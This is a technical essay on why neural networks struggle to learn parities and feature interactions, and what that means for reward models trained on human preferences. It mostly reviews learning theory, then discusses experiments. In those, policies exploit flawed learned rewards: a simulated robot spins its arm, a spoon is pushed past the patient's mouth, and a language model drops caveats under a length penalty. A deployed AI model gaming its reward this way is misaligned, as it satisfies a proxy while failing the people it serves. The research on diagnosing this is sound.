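Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues picked a random subset of d bits and trained a network to predict its parity. The network had one hidden layer of 10d ReLU units, each of which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. That is more than enough units to represent any parity on d bits. They used the hinge loss, which penalises predictions that are wrong or only narrowly right. Accuracy after a fixed number of training steps fell as d grew, and at about d = 30 the network did no better than chance in a reasonable time.

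Good performance on the training data can hide this failure. Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, trained a network with three hidden layers on 1,000 images, each a 13 × 13 grid of randomly black or white squares. Each image's label was whether its number of black squares was odd or even. The network learned to classify the training images correctly but did no better than guessing on new ones.

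### Learning from averages

The same obstacle affects any method that learns only from averages over the data. Kearns (1998) formalised such methods in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*. The learner makes statistical queries instead of seeing individual examples. Each query specifies a yes-or-no property of an example and its label, such as "the answer is technical and the labeller preferred it", and the learner receives the frequency of that property to within a stated tolerance. Kearns proved that no efficient algorithm can learn parities this way. In gradient descent on a whole dataset, each gradient is an average over examples, so the method fits this model if its gradients contain small errors.

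Uncorrelated candidates require so many queries because each query can be answered in a way that rules out only a limited number of them. With labels coded as +1 and −1, and answers as 1 for yes and 0 for no, let B be half the difference between the query's answers for the two possible labels of a given input. The target h affects the true frequency only through the average of B·h. Since |B| is at most ½ and the candidates are uncorrelated, the squares of these averages add up to at most ¼ over all candidates. At most 1/(4τ²) candidates can therefore have an average whose absolute value exceeds the tolerance τ. All the others are compatible with the same answer, so the query cannot distinguish between them.

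With a tolerance of 0.01, each query rules out at most 2,500 candidates. Eliminating the roughly one billion parities on 30 bits would take about 430,000 queries, and those on 100 bits would take about 5 × 10²⁶. Blum, Furst and colleagues extend this result to other classes of functions in *Weakly Learning DNF and Characterizing Statistical Query Learning Using Fourier Analysis*. If the number of nearly uncorrelated functions in a class grows faster than any polynomial in the number of bits, so does the number of queries needed to learn the class. With only polynomially many such functions, a modest number of queries is enough to do somewhat better than chance.

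### Ways around the bound

Individual examples can identify the hidden subset even when averages over examples do not. If the bits are coded as 0 and 1, and vᵢ is 1 when bit i belongs to the subset and 0 otherwise, each example gives a linear equation modulo 2. For instance, if the inputs 110, 011 and 111 have labels 1, 1 and 0, the equations are v₁ + v₂ = 1, v₂ + v₃ = 1 and v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = 0. Subtracting the first from the third gives v₃ = 1, so v₂ = 0 and v₁ = 1. This method, Gaussian elimination, quickly finds a parity on d bits from slightly more than d random examples.

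However, a single wrong label can ruin the answer that Gaussian elimination gives. The fastest method in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (2000) for learning parities with random label errors takes only slightly less than exponential time. Human preference labels contain many errors and disagreements, so Gaussian elimination is of little practical use for training a reward model.

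Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) also uses individual examples or small batches, so the variance bound doesn't settle whether it can learn parities. Abbe and Sandon raised this objection in 2018, and their 2020 paper, *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that SGD can learn them. For any class of functions that some algorithm can learn efficiently from examples, they construct a network and starting weights from which SGD, using one example per step, also learns the class efficiently. The starting weights don't depend on which function is the target; in effect, they encode the other algorithm, which SGD then runs.

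Descent on the exact average gradient doesn't have this power once we add even a tiny amount of noise. Abbe and Sandon show that, for large enough d and with mild limits on step size, noisy descent can't beat chance at learning a random parity by more than 2^(−d/10) in fewer than 2^(d/10) steps. Their positive result is best read as a counterexample to the claim that SGD can never learn parities, and it gives little reason to expect success from the random starting weights people normally use.

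The bound also applies only to a target chosen at random from many candidates, so it doesn't show that any particular parity is hard to learn. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note, for example, that a suitable recurrent network can learn the parity of all d bits. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, partly close this gap. They prove that ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained by slightly noisy gradient descent, fail to learn any fixed parity above a minimum size. The starting weights also matter. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, prove that gradient descent can efficiently learn the parity of all the bits when each starting weight is chosen at random from two opposite values, but that adding enough Gaussian noise to those weights prevents it.

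### Small interactions among many features

A reward could more plausibly depend on an interaction among three or five features than on the parity of 50. A parity of k bits out of d is called sparse when k is much smaller than d. There are 161,700 ways to choose 3 bits from 100, and about 8.25 trillion ways to choose 5 from 1,000. With a tolerance of 0.01, the argument above implies at least 65 queries in the first case and 3.3 billion in the second.

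Training is limited by computation rather than information. Each label supplies at most one bit, and 43 bits are enough to tell 8.25 trillion candidates apart. A few dozen correct labels would therefore usually identify the five features if we had enough computation to check every candidate against them.

Ordinary training can find small sparse parities. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, tested 15 network designs on parities of 2, 3 or 4 bits out of 10, 20 or 30, drawing new examples at every step. For every combination of design, batch size, loss function and type of random starting weights, at least one of four learning rates reached 100% accuracy in at least a fifth of 25 runs. The successful runs took at most 100,000 steps. The number of steps grew roughly as n^O(k), a power of the total number of bits, n, with an exponent proportional to the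 number of bits in the parity, k. This is close to the best possible for algorithms that use statistical queries, although the exponent got worse for larger n.

With most designs, the error stayed near chance for a long time and then fell suddenly. Barak and colleagues saw no early successes in a million runs, which is evidence that SGD was not searching at random, since a random search would sometimes succeed early.

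Consider five ±1 bits, a target y = x₁x₂, and a single ReLU unit whose weights are all 1. The unit is active when most of the bits are +1. Suppose the loss is −y times the unit's output, so that descent increases the agreement between y and the output. The push on weight i is the average of y·xᵢ, counting inputs that leave the unit inactive as zero. Since y·x₁ = x₂, and x₂ is more often +1 when the unit is active, the push on the first weight is positive, at 3/16. The second weight gets the same push, and the other three each get −1/16. The gradient separates the relevant bits from the irrelevant ones because the unit is active on only some inputs, even though no bit correlates with y over the whole dataset.

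For this kind of unit, the signal shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−(k−1)/2), so detecting it takes about n^(k−1) examples. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that is 10,000 examples for 3 bits out of 100 and a trillion for 5 bits out of 1,000.

### Why the loss stays flat

Barak and colleagues explain the long plateau with a simplified network. It divides the inputs into k blocks, each with one relevant bit, computes a weighted sum of each block, and multiplies the sums. If the loss is again −y times the output, each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other k − 1 relevant weights. The irrelevant weights have an average gradient of zero.

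Suppose k = 3 and every weight starts at 1. The relevant weights stay equal, so each grows at a rate of w², which gives w = 1/(1 − t). The weight reaches 2 at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99. If each block also has 10,000 irrelevant bits with weights of 1, they contribute random noise with a typical size of 100, so the relevant bit doesn't stand out until about 99% of the time has passed. The relevant weights grow throughout, but the error rate barely changes for most of that time. Barak and colleagues prove that, for parities of three or more bits, this network has an error of at least 49% for nearly all of its training time.

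Parity can be hard to learn even without bad local minima, which are points where every small change to the weights makes the loss worse even though a much better solution exists elsewhere. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) show this in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*. They study tree tensor networks, which combine their inputs through a tree of operations that are each linear in every input separately. These networks can represent every parity, so the statistical-query bound applies to them. For any target that the network can represent exactly, they prove that every local minimum is a global minimum, provided that its weights are the smallest that produce the same output. Even without that condition, every point that isn't already optimal has a path to a lower loss along which the loss never increases.

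Such a path can still be extremely flat. For the parity of n bits, Furman and colleagues identify a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some directions. Moving a small distance r away from it lowers the loss by at most a constant times r^(n/2 + 1). With 32 bits, the exponent is 17, so a step of length 0.1 lowers the loss by at most a constant times 10⁻¹⁷. They suggest that flat saddles like this one make parity slow to learn, but they don't prove that training from ordinary starting weights gets stuck there. The bound applies to squared loss averaged over all inputs, and they give counterexamples where its conditions don't hold and it fails.

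### Consequences for a reward model

When a reward model trains from scratch on raw features and the reward is a parity of several of them, the loss may plateau exactly as it would if those features were irrelevant. A developer who stops training during the plateau will get a model that gives every answer roughly the same score. If the reward also has main effects, the model will probably learn those, and the drop in loss may make training look finished. Developers can't reliably use validation loss to distinguish an interaction that is slow to learn from noise in the labels.

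When Barak and colleagues trained networks repeatedly on the same limited set of examples, some fitted the training data long before they suddenly began to predict new examples correctly, a pattern known as grokking. Stopping when validation loss stops improving, a common way to prevent overfitting, could end such a run too early.

More detailed labels can help a great deal. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a network several images, each containing a sloping line, and asked for the parity of the slopes. When they trained it only on the final answer, learning slowed as they added images, until they saw no progress. Training was much faster when they also labelled the slope in each image. Similarly, the developer of a reward model could ask labellers about the relevant features as well as which answer they prefer, but only if the developer already has some idea of what those features are.

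These results don't show that reward models generally miss interactions. 100 features form only 4,950 pairs, and the experiments suggest ordinary training can handle problems of that size. Most rewards are also less extreme than parity. If a reward requires ten independent features, each present half the time, then each feature's correlation with the reward is only about 0.03, which 10,000 examples are enough to detect. With a ten-feature parity, each feature's correlation with the reward is exactly zero regardless of the number of examples.

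Individual features are informative about their parity when the features aren't balanced. If three independent features are each present 90% of the time, each has a correlation of about 0.45 with their parity. Abbe and Sandon argued in 2018 that natural tasks contain many such correlations. For example, the objects in a photograph are correlated with whether it was taken outdoors, which is correlated with whether the top-left pixel is sky blue. These correlations can show a learner which features matter, and simpler terms in the reward can sometimes help it learn the interaction itself.

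The candidate counts also assume that the network starts with only raw features. Most reward models for text start from a pretrained language model, which may already represent a combination such as "too technical for this reader" as a single feature. The interaction could then be as easy to learn as a main effect.

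## When do simpler terms lead a learner to the interaction?

A reward that depends on four features together usually also depends on some of them individually or in pairs. A network trained by gradient descent can learn these simpler terms first, and what it learns from them can make the four-feature interaction much easier to find.

### Climbing a staircase

Compare two functions of the same four bits, which are balanced, independent and hidden among d bits in all:

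z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄

z₁z₂z₃z₄

Both functions contain the four-way product. The second is a parity, so no single bit, pair or triple correlates with it. In *The staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) call the first a staircase function because each term adds one bit to the term before it. More generally, a function has the staircase property if every term with two or more bits can be formed by adding one bit to another of the function's terms.

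A single unit shows why the first term helps with the second. Suppose the unit computes (1 + u₁z₁ + u₂z₂)², both weights start at 0.01, and the loss is again −y times the output. Expanding the square gives z₁, z₂ and z₁z₂ coefficients of 2u₁, 2u₂ and 2u₁u₂. If the target y is z₁z₂ alone, the average of y times the output is 2u₁u₂. The push on each weight is then twice the other weight, or 0.02, so both grow slowly at first.

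If the target is z₁ + z₁z₂, that average becomes 2u₁ + 2u₁u₂. The push on u₁ is 2 + 2u₂, which is about 2 from the start. The push on u₂ is still 2u₁, but it grows a hundredfold, from 0.02 to 2, by the time u₁ reaches 1, so learning z₁ makes z₂ much easier to detect.

Abbe and colleagues prove that a network can climb the whole staircase this way. Their proof uses a sparsely connected network that trains one unit at a time, and each unit can learn the product of two of its inputs. A unit stays at zero unless its product correlates with the part of the target that the network hasn't yet learned:

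| Output so far | Still to learn | Next useful product |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | z₁ times the constant 1 |
| z₁ | z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | z₁ times z₂ |
| z₁ + z₁z₂ | z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | z₁z₂ times z₃ |
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ | z₁z₂z₃z₄ | z₁z₂z₃ times z₄ |

When the target is z₁z₂z₃z₄ alone, the process never starts, because no product of two inputs correlates with it. The theorem guarantees that training time for staircase functions grows only polynomially with problem size, but the explicit bound contains an exponent of 2,394, so it is useless for estimating how long training takes.

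The experiments in the 2021 paper used a more standard network, with five layers of 40 ReLU units and shortcut connections that skip layers. The input had 30 bits. One target was the staircase on ten of them, and the other was the product of the same ten. With identical settings, the network learned the staircase almost perfectly but did no better on the product than a trivial prediction. Abbe and colleagues also tracked how the network's output correlated with each of the staircase's terms during training. The network learned the terms in order of size, ending with the ten-way product, which it couldn't learn when that product was the whole target.

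The staircase has ten times the variance of the single product, which might have made it easier to learn. A second set of runs therefore scaled the two targets to the same variance and reused a fixed set of 60,000 examples. The network again learned only the staircase.

### Measuring the largest jump

Many functions have some simpler terms but lack a full staircase. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure the size of the gaps with a quantity called the leap. To calculate it, write the function as a sum of products and put the products in some order. For each product, count the bits that appear in none of the earlier ones, and take the largest count. The leap is the smallest value of this maximum that any order can achieve. If S₁, …, Sₘ are the sets of bits in the products with nonzero coefficients, then

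Leap = min over orders π of max over i of |S_π(i) \ (S_π(1) ∪ … ∪ S_π(i−1))|

They conjecture that online SGD, which uses a new example at every step, learns a function of leap k in about d^max(k−1, 1) steps. The last column of this table applies that formula to d = 100, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors:

| Function | New bits in each term | Leap | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 100 |
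| z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 2, 2 | 2 | 100 |
| z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 4 | 4 | 1,000,000 |
| z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆z₇ | 1, 2, 4 | 4 | 1,000,000 |

Adding one intermediate term to the four-way product cuts the number of steps from about d³ to about d. The conjecture covers balanced ±1 bits and normally distributed inputs, and allows for exceptions at special combinations of coefficients. It assumes that the number of relevant bits stays fixed as d grows, and that the network is fully connected with ordinary random starting weights.

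Abbe and colleagues prove a version of this claim only for normally distributed inputs and a two-layer network. They train the first layer before the second and limit the size of the weights. The target must be either a single product or a nested series of products, each at least two factors longer than the last. For ±1 bits, they prove a matching lower bound of order d^Leap on the number of queries. This bound applies to methods that learn from noisy averages, but not directly to online SGD.

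They also trained a network on 100 balanced bits without the proof's modifications. The target was the sum of z₁ and the products of the first 5, first 9 and first 14 bits. The error fell in four drops separated by long plateaus. The network took roughly d steps to learn z₁, d³ for each of the next two terms and d⁴ for the last, as the conjecture predicts for jumps of 1, 4, 4 and 5 bits.

A small leap doesn't guarantee easy learning when many features matter, because the leap counts only new features. Suppose a reward contains a main effect for each of 50 features plus the parity of all 50. Its leap is 1, because the main effects introduce the features one at a time. But the network still has to construct a 50-way product, and Abbe and colleagues warn that this may be hard for SGD.

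### Why AND is easier than parity

The expansion of AND given earlier contains every product of its bits, all with equal coefficients. A learner can therefore pick up the required features one at a time, so AND has leap 1. OR's expansion contains the same products with different signs, so it also has leap 1.

The conjecture doesn't strictly cover AND, because AND's equal coefficients could be one of the exceptions. This probably doesn't matter in practice, because every required feature has a main effect, and a single ReLU unit can compute AND by summing the features and subtracting a threshold that only the full set exceeds.

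The drawback is that each coefficient is only 2⁻ᵏ, so every added requirement halves the main effects. They can still be easy to detect. If a reward requires five particular features out of 1,000, and each feature is present half the time, 2,000 examples are enough to distinguish the five from the rest. By the leap formula, learning the parity of the same five features would take about a trillion steps.

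How hard AND is to learn depends mainly on how many features it requires, and much less on the number of candidate features. If it requires 20 balanced features, only about one answer in a million has them all, which also makes conjunctive rewards hard to use in reinforcement learning.

The earlier crossover between detailed answers and emergencies also has leap 1. With a = +1 for an emergency and b = +1 for a detailed answer, the table of rewards is

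6 + b − 3ab

Emergencies have no main effect, so an additive model would ignore them. But the main effect of detail introduces b, and the product then adds only one new feature, so this reward has leap 1. The XOR between reader and style has leap 2 because its only term, apart from the constant, is the product. Since max(k − 1, 1) is 1 in both cases, the conjectured number of steps is roughly proportional to d for either reward. Ordinary training should therefore be able to learn crossovers between two features. The conjectured number of steps grows much faster with d for pure interactions among three or more.

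### Unbalanced data

A parity that has no simpler terms on balanced data acquires them when the bits are unbalanced. Let y be the product of k independent ±1 bits, each with mean m. Since x₁² = 1, the average of x₁y is the average product of the other k − 1 bits, which is mᵏ⁻¹. The average of x₁ multiplied by the average of y is m·mᵏ. The covariance of x₁ and y is the difference between these:

mᵏ⁻¹ − mᵏ⁺¹ = mᵏ⁻¹(1 − m²)

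For a parity of two or more balanced bits, each bit's covariance with y is zero. Bits outside the parity have zero covariance with y at any value of m, so any bit with nonzero covariance must be in the parity.

| How often each feature is present | m | 3-bit parity | 5-bit parity | 10-bit parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.188 | 0.047 | 0.001 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.230 | 0.147 | 0.048 |
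| 99% | 0.98 | 0.038 | 0.037 | 0.033 |

The covariance falls again when features are nearly always present, because they rarely change. It is largest when m² = (k − 1)/(k + 1), or when each feature is present about 85% of the time for a three-bit parity and 95% for a ten-bit one.

Imbalance also creates the intermediate terms. If we write each bit as m plus its deviation from m, the product of k bits expands to include every smaller product of their deviations. The staircase paper points out that biased parities written this way have the staircase property, although its theorem covers only balanced bits.

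One of the 2021 experiments suggests that the simpler terms help the network learn, and that imbalance alone does not. Abbe and colleagues drew bits that were +1 three quarters of the time and made the target a product of seven scaled deviations. This target has no simpler terms, and the network failed to learn it. The network did learn a staircase built from the same deviations.

This creates a trade-off in collecting preference data. Balanced data make an interaction easy to measure if you already know which features to check, but they can remove the correlations that would lead a network to it. With unbalanced data, a network may appear to do well without learning the interaction. For example, when three features are each present 90% of the time, an additive fit explains about 60% of the variance of their parity. But it scores an answer with two features missing below an answer with one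 missing, even though the parity is +1 when two are missing and −1 when one is.

### Easier examples first

A curriculum presents simpler examples before harder ones. In *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023) study data that mix sparse inputs, where few bits are on, with dense ones. They prove that in some settings a two-layer ReLU network can learn parities of many bits if noisy gradient descent trains it on the sparse examples first. If the same examples come in no particular order, no fully connected network, even a wider or deeper one, can learn the parities by noisy gradient descent in the same number of steps.

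The covariance formula suggests why training on sparse inputs first helps. Sparse inputs are unbalanced, so they reveal which bits belong to the parity, and the network can use this information when it later trains on dense inputs. In an unordered mixture, the dense examples dilute the signal. For a reward model, a rough equivalent would be to start with comparisons between answers that have at most one or two faults.

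### Teaching the intermediate steps

Instead of hoping that the data contain useful simpler terms, a developer can train a model on the steps of the calculation. Language models that use chain of thought write out intermediate results before giving an answer. For parity, these results can be running products:

y₁ = x₁x₂, y₂ = y₁x₃, y₃ = y₂x₄, …

Each step computes the parity of two bits. After the first step, one of those bits is the previous result, so the model has to find only one new bit. To learn the parity of 10 bits out of 100, it chooses among at most 100 candidates at each later step, instead of among 17 trillion possible sets of ten.

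Wies and colleagues (2023) and Kim and Suzuki (2025) both divided parity into two-bit steps. Kim and Suzuki proved that a one-layer transformer, a small version of the network behind most language models, can learn parity in a single gradient update if it trains on each step with the correct earlier steps in view. Lyu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently*, build on that result by comparing several kinds of feedback:

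| Training method | Feedback on each step | Result for parity |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, given the correct earlier steps | The correct result | Learns all steps at once |
| Supervised, using the model's own earlier steps | The correct result | Learns one step per update |
| Reinforcement learning with step rewards | Whether the step follows from the model's previous one | Learns all steps at once |
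| Reinforcement learning with a final reward | None | Almost no information in the gradient |

The second method is slower because a mistake in an early step makes the correct later results useless as feedback. Step rewards avoid this problem because a model that gets y₁ wrong but then multiplies it by x₃ correctly still earns a reward for the second step.

Lyu and colleagues show that the variance bound for parities from the previous section also applies to the policy gradient when the reward depends only on the last step. Writing intermediate steps is therefore not enough with this reward if the model has no information about which steps to write.

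Their positive results rely heavily on the transformer's built-in mask, which makes each step attend only to the step before it. The mask provides the structure of the solution, so the transformer only has to learn which bits to combine. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) studies the parity of all the input bits and derives a much better bound on the error with chain of thought than without it. This comparison suggests that learning without the steps is harder, although a weaker bound doesn't prove it.

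### Rewarding only the final answer

Models that can already produce the steps are in a different position. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to continue sequences that began with 50 random bits. In a fraction p of the sequences, all the running products followed the bits, and in the rest only the final parity did. When p was 0.75, the models soon learned to write out the products and get the right answer. When p was 0.25, their most likely answers were short and no better than guesses, even after training on more than ten million sequences. The change between these two outcomes came at a p of about 1/3.

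A short calculation explains the threshold. Every long sequence starts with x₁, and so do half of the short ones, because the parity equals x₁ half the time. Among sequences that start with x₁, the long ones make up a share of

p/(p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p/(1 + p)

This is above one half only when p is above 1/3. When p is below 1/3, a model that always picks the most likely continuation stops after one number. It has still learned the long method, and uses it with probability p if its answers are sampled at random.

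Tsilivis and colleagues then switched to reinforcement learning. With p = 0.25, the accuracy of the most likely answer rose from chance to 100% after a handful of updates, and that answer's length grew from 1 number to 50. In most of their settings, rewarding correct final answers was enough. Long answers are nearly always right and short ones are right half the time, so long answers make up 2p/(1 + p) of the rewarded ones. Training on the rewarded answers raises the share of long answers from 25% to 40% in one round and to 57% in the next. The reward made a skill the model had learned from the demonstrations more common. When reinforcement learning began too early, answers grew longer but didn't always become accurate.

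Without demonstrations of the full method, easier problems can play a similar role. If a problem takes n steps and the model gets each step right with probability q, the average final reward is qⁿ, assuming that lucky guesses earn nothing. This average rises with q at a rate of n·qⁿ⁻¹, which at q = 1/2 is 1 for a one-step problem and about 0.0009 for a 15-step problem. Because the final reward requires every step to be right, long problems give very little feedback until the model is already good at the individual steps.

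*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for a different task. The model is given two chains of connected points and a starting point, and has to find the end of the chain that contains the starting point. The reward depends only on the final answer, and the model begins with a slight preference for moving forwards along a chain. If enough training examples start near the end, a simplified one-layer transformer learns to follow chains of any length, in time polynomial in the chain length. If every example starts far from the end, the model's behaviour barely changes even after exponentially long training.

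They found a similar pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, to solve systems of arithmetic equations:

| Difficulty of training problems | Accuracy at difficulty 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| Even mix of 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| Even mix of 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The model trained only on problems up to difficulty 10 did far better on the hardest problems than the model trained only on those. Easy problems still helped when Ran-Milo and colleagues held the number of difficulty levels constant, so a more varied training set didn't explain the gain. Training only on very simple problems also failed, so the model seems to need a range of difficulties.

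Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025) give a more general account in *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning*, with parity as a worked example. Their starting model can multiply bits but picks each bit to include at random. With 100 bits to choose from, it would produce the full chain for a particular five-bit parity, including the decision to stop, about once in 10¹² attempts. If training instead lengthens the chain by one bit at a time, each stage succeeds about once in 100 attempts. They prove that the number of samples grows polynomially with this curriculum and exponentially without it. However, a developer has to know the right sequence of easier tasks, which is rarely as obvious when the reward reflects human judgement.

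### Which terms come first, and whether the rest follow

In the experiments with staircases and leaps, networks learned low-order terms before high-order ones. There is some evidence of the same order outside artificial targets. The staircase paper cites Kalimeris and colleagues (2019), who found that simple networks on many real datasets first fit something close to a linear classifier and then gradually improved on it. Lyu and colleagues cite research that describes a bias towards low-degree functions in transformers, and suggest it as one reason transformers struggle with parities.

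A network that learns the simple terms first can go on to learn higher-order ones. In the leap experiment, the network eventually learned a 14-way product, and the networks in the study by Kalimeris and colleagues kept improving after the linear stage. But this doesn't always happen. In the 2021 experiments, networks did not learn the ten-way product without its staircase. Even when a network can learn the higher-order terms, each larger jump can take many times longer than all the training before it, so a training run of fixed length may end on a plateau.

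Developers who suspect a particular interaction can check for this by repeating, at several points during training, the earlier test that scores an answer from each of the four cells. If the reward model's estimate of the interaction is still moving towards the value implied by human ratings of the same answers when training ends, the run stopped too soon. An estimate that stays near zero is harder to interpret, because the model could be on a long plateau or could never learn the interaction.

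## Do reward models learned from human preferences miss interactions?

Researchers have documented many cases of reward models relying on shallow features, such as answer length. They have tested less directly whether reward models miss interactions between features, and evidence for one claim isn't evidence for the other. A reward model could overvalue length and still reward a referral only when the reader will see it, or it could ignore length and still score every other feature separately.

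### Accurate reward models, failing robots

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a patient with a spoon and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. Each task had a known true reward, which they used to label 52,326 pairs of trajectories. They trained a neural network on these labels to learn a reward, then trained a policy on that reward for a million steps.

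| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success rate with learned reward | Success rate with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the worse policy above the policy trained on the true reward. The learned reward was therefore at fault, since reinforcement learning had found behaviour that scored highly on it.

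In the reaching task, the reward model clearly relied on a shallow feature. High speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, so the robot folded its arm and spun quickly. Performance improved drastically when Tien and colleagues removed inputs irrelevant to the true reward, such as joint angles and velocities. The learned reward for speed is a spurious main effect, and it would have reduced performance just as much in a task without interactions.

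In the feeding task, the reward model learned to reward a lower signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, instead of a shorter distance. The robot therefore moved the spoon past the mouth and towards the back of the patient's head. The true reward contains a crossover interaction between direction and position, because the same movement helps when the spoon is in front of the mouth and harms when it is behind. Most training trajectories approached from the front, so the data contained few examples in which the spoon was already past the mouth.

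The scratching task is the closest example of a reward model missing a combination of features. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the target, has moved far enough since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. The reward model still failed after the researchers gave it more data, a larger network, error-free preferences and all the relevant inputs, and removed the irrelevant ones. Performance rose sharply when they added one input recording whether the robot had just completed a scratch.

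Tien and colleagues suspect that the model picked up simple correlations among a few variables, which kept it from learning a relation among many variables that each matter only in some contexts. That fits the tendency of networks to learn low-order terms first, but the experiment doesn't isolate this cause, because the extra input also saved the network from computing distances and thresholds. The standard network was also small, with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, and started from random weights, unlike most reward models for text.

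### Shallow features in language reward models

Reward models for text have similar weaknesses. *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) found that reward models became less accurate when a language model rewrote test answers to add padding, capitalise or misspell harmful words, or repeat harmful phrases.

Suppressing one shallow feature can move optimisation onto another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, against a reward model from the Skywork series. They subtracted a penalty of λ points for every 100 tokens (roughly, word fragments) and compared λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each value. As the penalty rose to its highest value, these averages changed:

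| Measure | No penalty | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Response length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The model's confidence also became a worse guide to whether its answers were right, although its accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Training without the length penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues note that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models tend to favour confident answers.

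This experiment supports the claim about shallow features but gives little evidence about combinations. A purely additive reward could produce the same result, because shortening an answer removes its caveats along with its padding. The paper measures how much a reward model relies on each feature by the coefficients in the best linear fit to the reward. That fit includes no products of features, so any interaction ends up in the part of the reward it leaves unexplained.

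They also re-evaluated a published correction that removes the relationship between length and reward across a whole set of answers. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the correction cut the average size of the correlation across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models ended up with negative correlations, and for three of them the correlation was larger in size than before the correction. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, all five ended up with positive correlations. The relationship between length and the corrected reward therefore depended on the type of prompt, which the pooled correlation did not show.

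### What a feature audit leaves out

A feature audit estimates how much a reward model pays for each labelled feature. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, audited two open-source reward models on 160,800 pairs of conversations from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless preferences. One of the models had trained on this dataset and the other hadn't. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each conversation for 19 features, including helpfulness, harmlessness, eloquence and positive sentiment. The researchers then fitted the regression

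r = α + β₁t₁ + β₂t₂ + … + error

Here each t is 1 if the conversation has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, each β is the feature's "imprint" on the reward, and α is a separate constant for each pair. The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 in the model that hadn't trained on the dataset and 2.09 in the one that had. The imprint of eloquence was 1.40 in the first model and 0.81 in the second.

The regression contains no products of features, and neither do the paper's other regressions, which predict how training changes the scores and when the reward model disagrees with people. The audit therefore can't show whether a reward model has learned an interaction.

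For example, suppose a reward model gives 1 point to answers that are both helpful and harmless, and 0 to all others. Helpfulness then adds 1 point to a harmless answer and nothing to a harmful one. If the two features are independent, the imprint of helpfulness equals the share of answers that are harmless, so the same reward model has an imprint of 0.9 in a dataset where 90% of answers are harmless and 0.5 in one where half are. If helpfulness is also evenly split in the second dataset, a reward model that gives 1 point to answers with at least one of the features would have the same imprints, because AND and OR have the same main effects when both features are balanced.

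In 26% of pairs, the reward model trained on the dataset preferred the answer that people had rejected. Revel and colleagues attribute this partly to noisy or ambiguous labels, since GPT-4 Turbo also tended to disagree with people on those pairs. This is plausible, but a missing interaction would also cause disagreements, and a regression with only main effects can't show how much each contributes.

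Adding products of features to the regression would be easy. Nineteen features give 171 pairwise products, which is few for a dataset of this size, although some combinations may be too rare to measure. The separate constant for each pair of conversations absorbs the effect of anything the two share, including the prompt. But the regression could still include the product of a prompt feature and an answer feature, such as "emergency" and "detailed", because that product can differ between two answers to the same prompt.

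### Scoring four versions of an answer

The earlier four-cell test measures an interaction directly. For four answers to the same prompt, with feature A, feature B, both and neither, the interaction in the reward model's scores is

I = r(AB) − r(A) − r(B) + r(neither)

An additive reward gives I = 0. Preference data can't determine the overall level of a prompt's scores, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the differences between answers' scores. This doesn't affect the test, since adding the same constant to all four scores leaves I unchanged.

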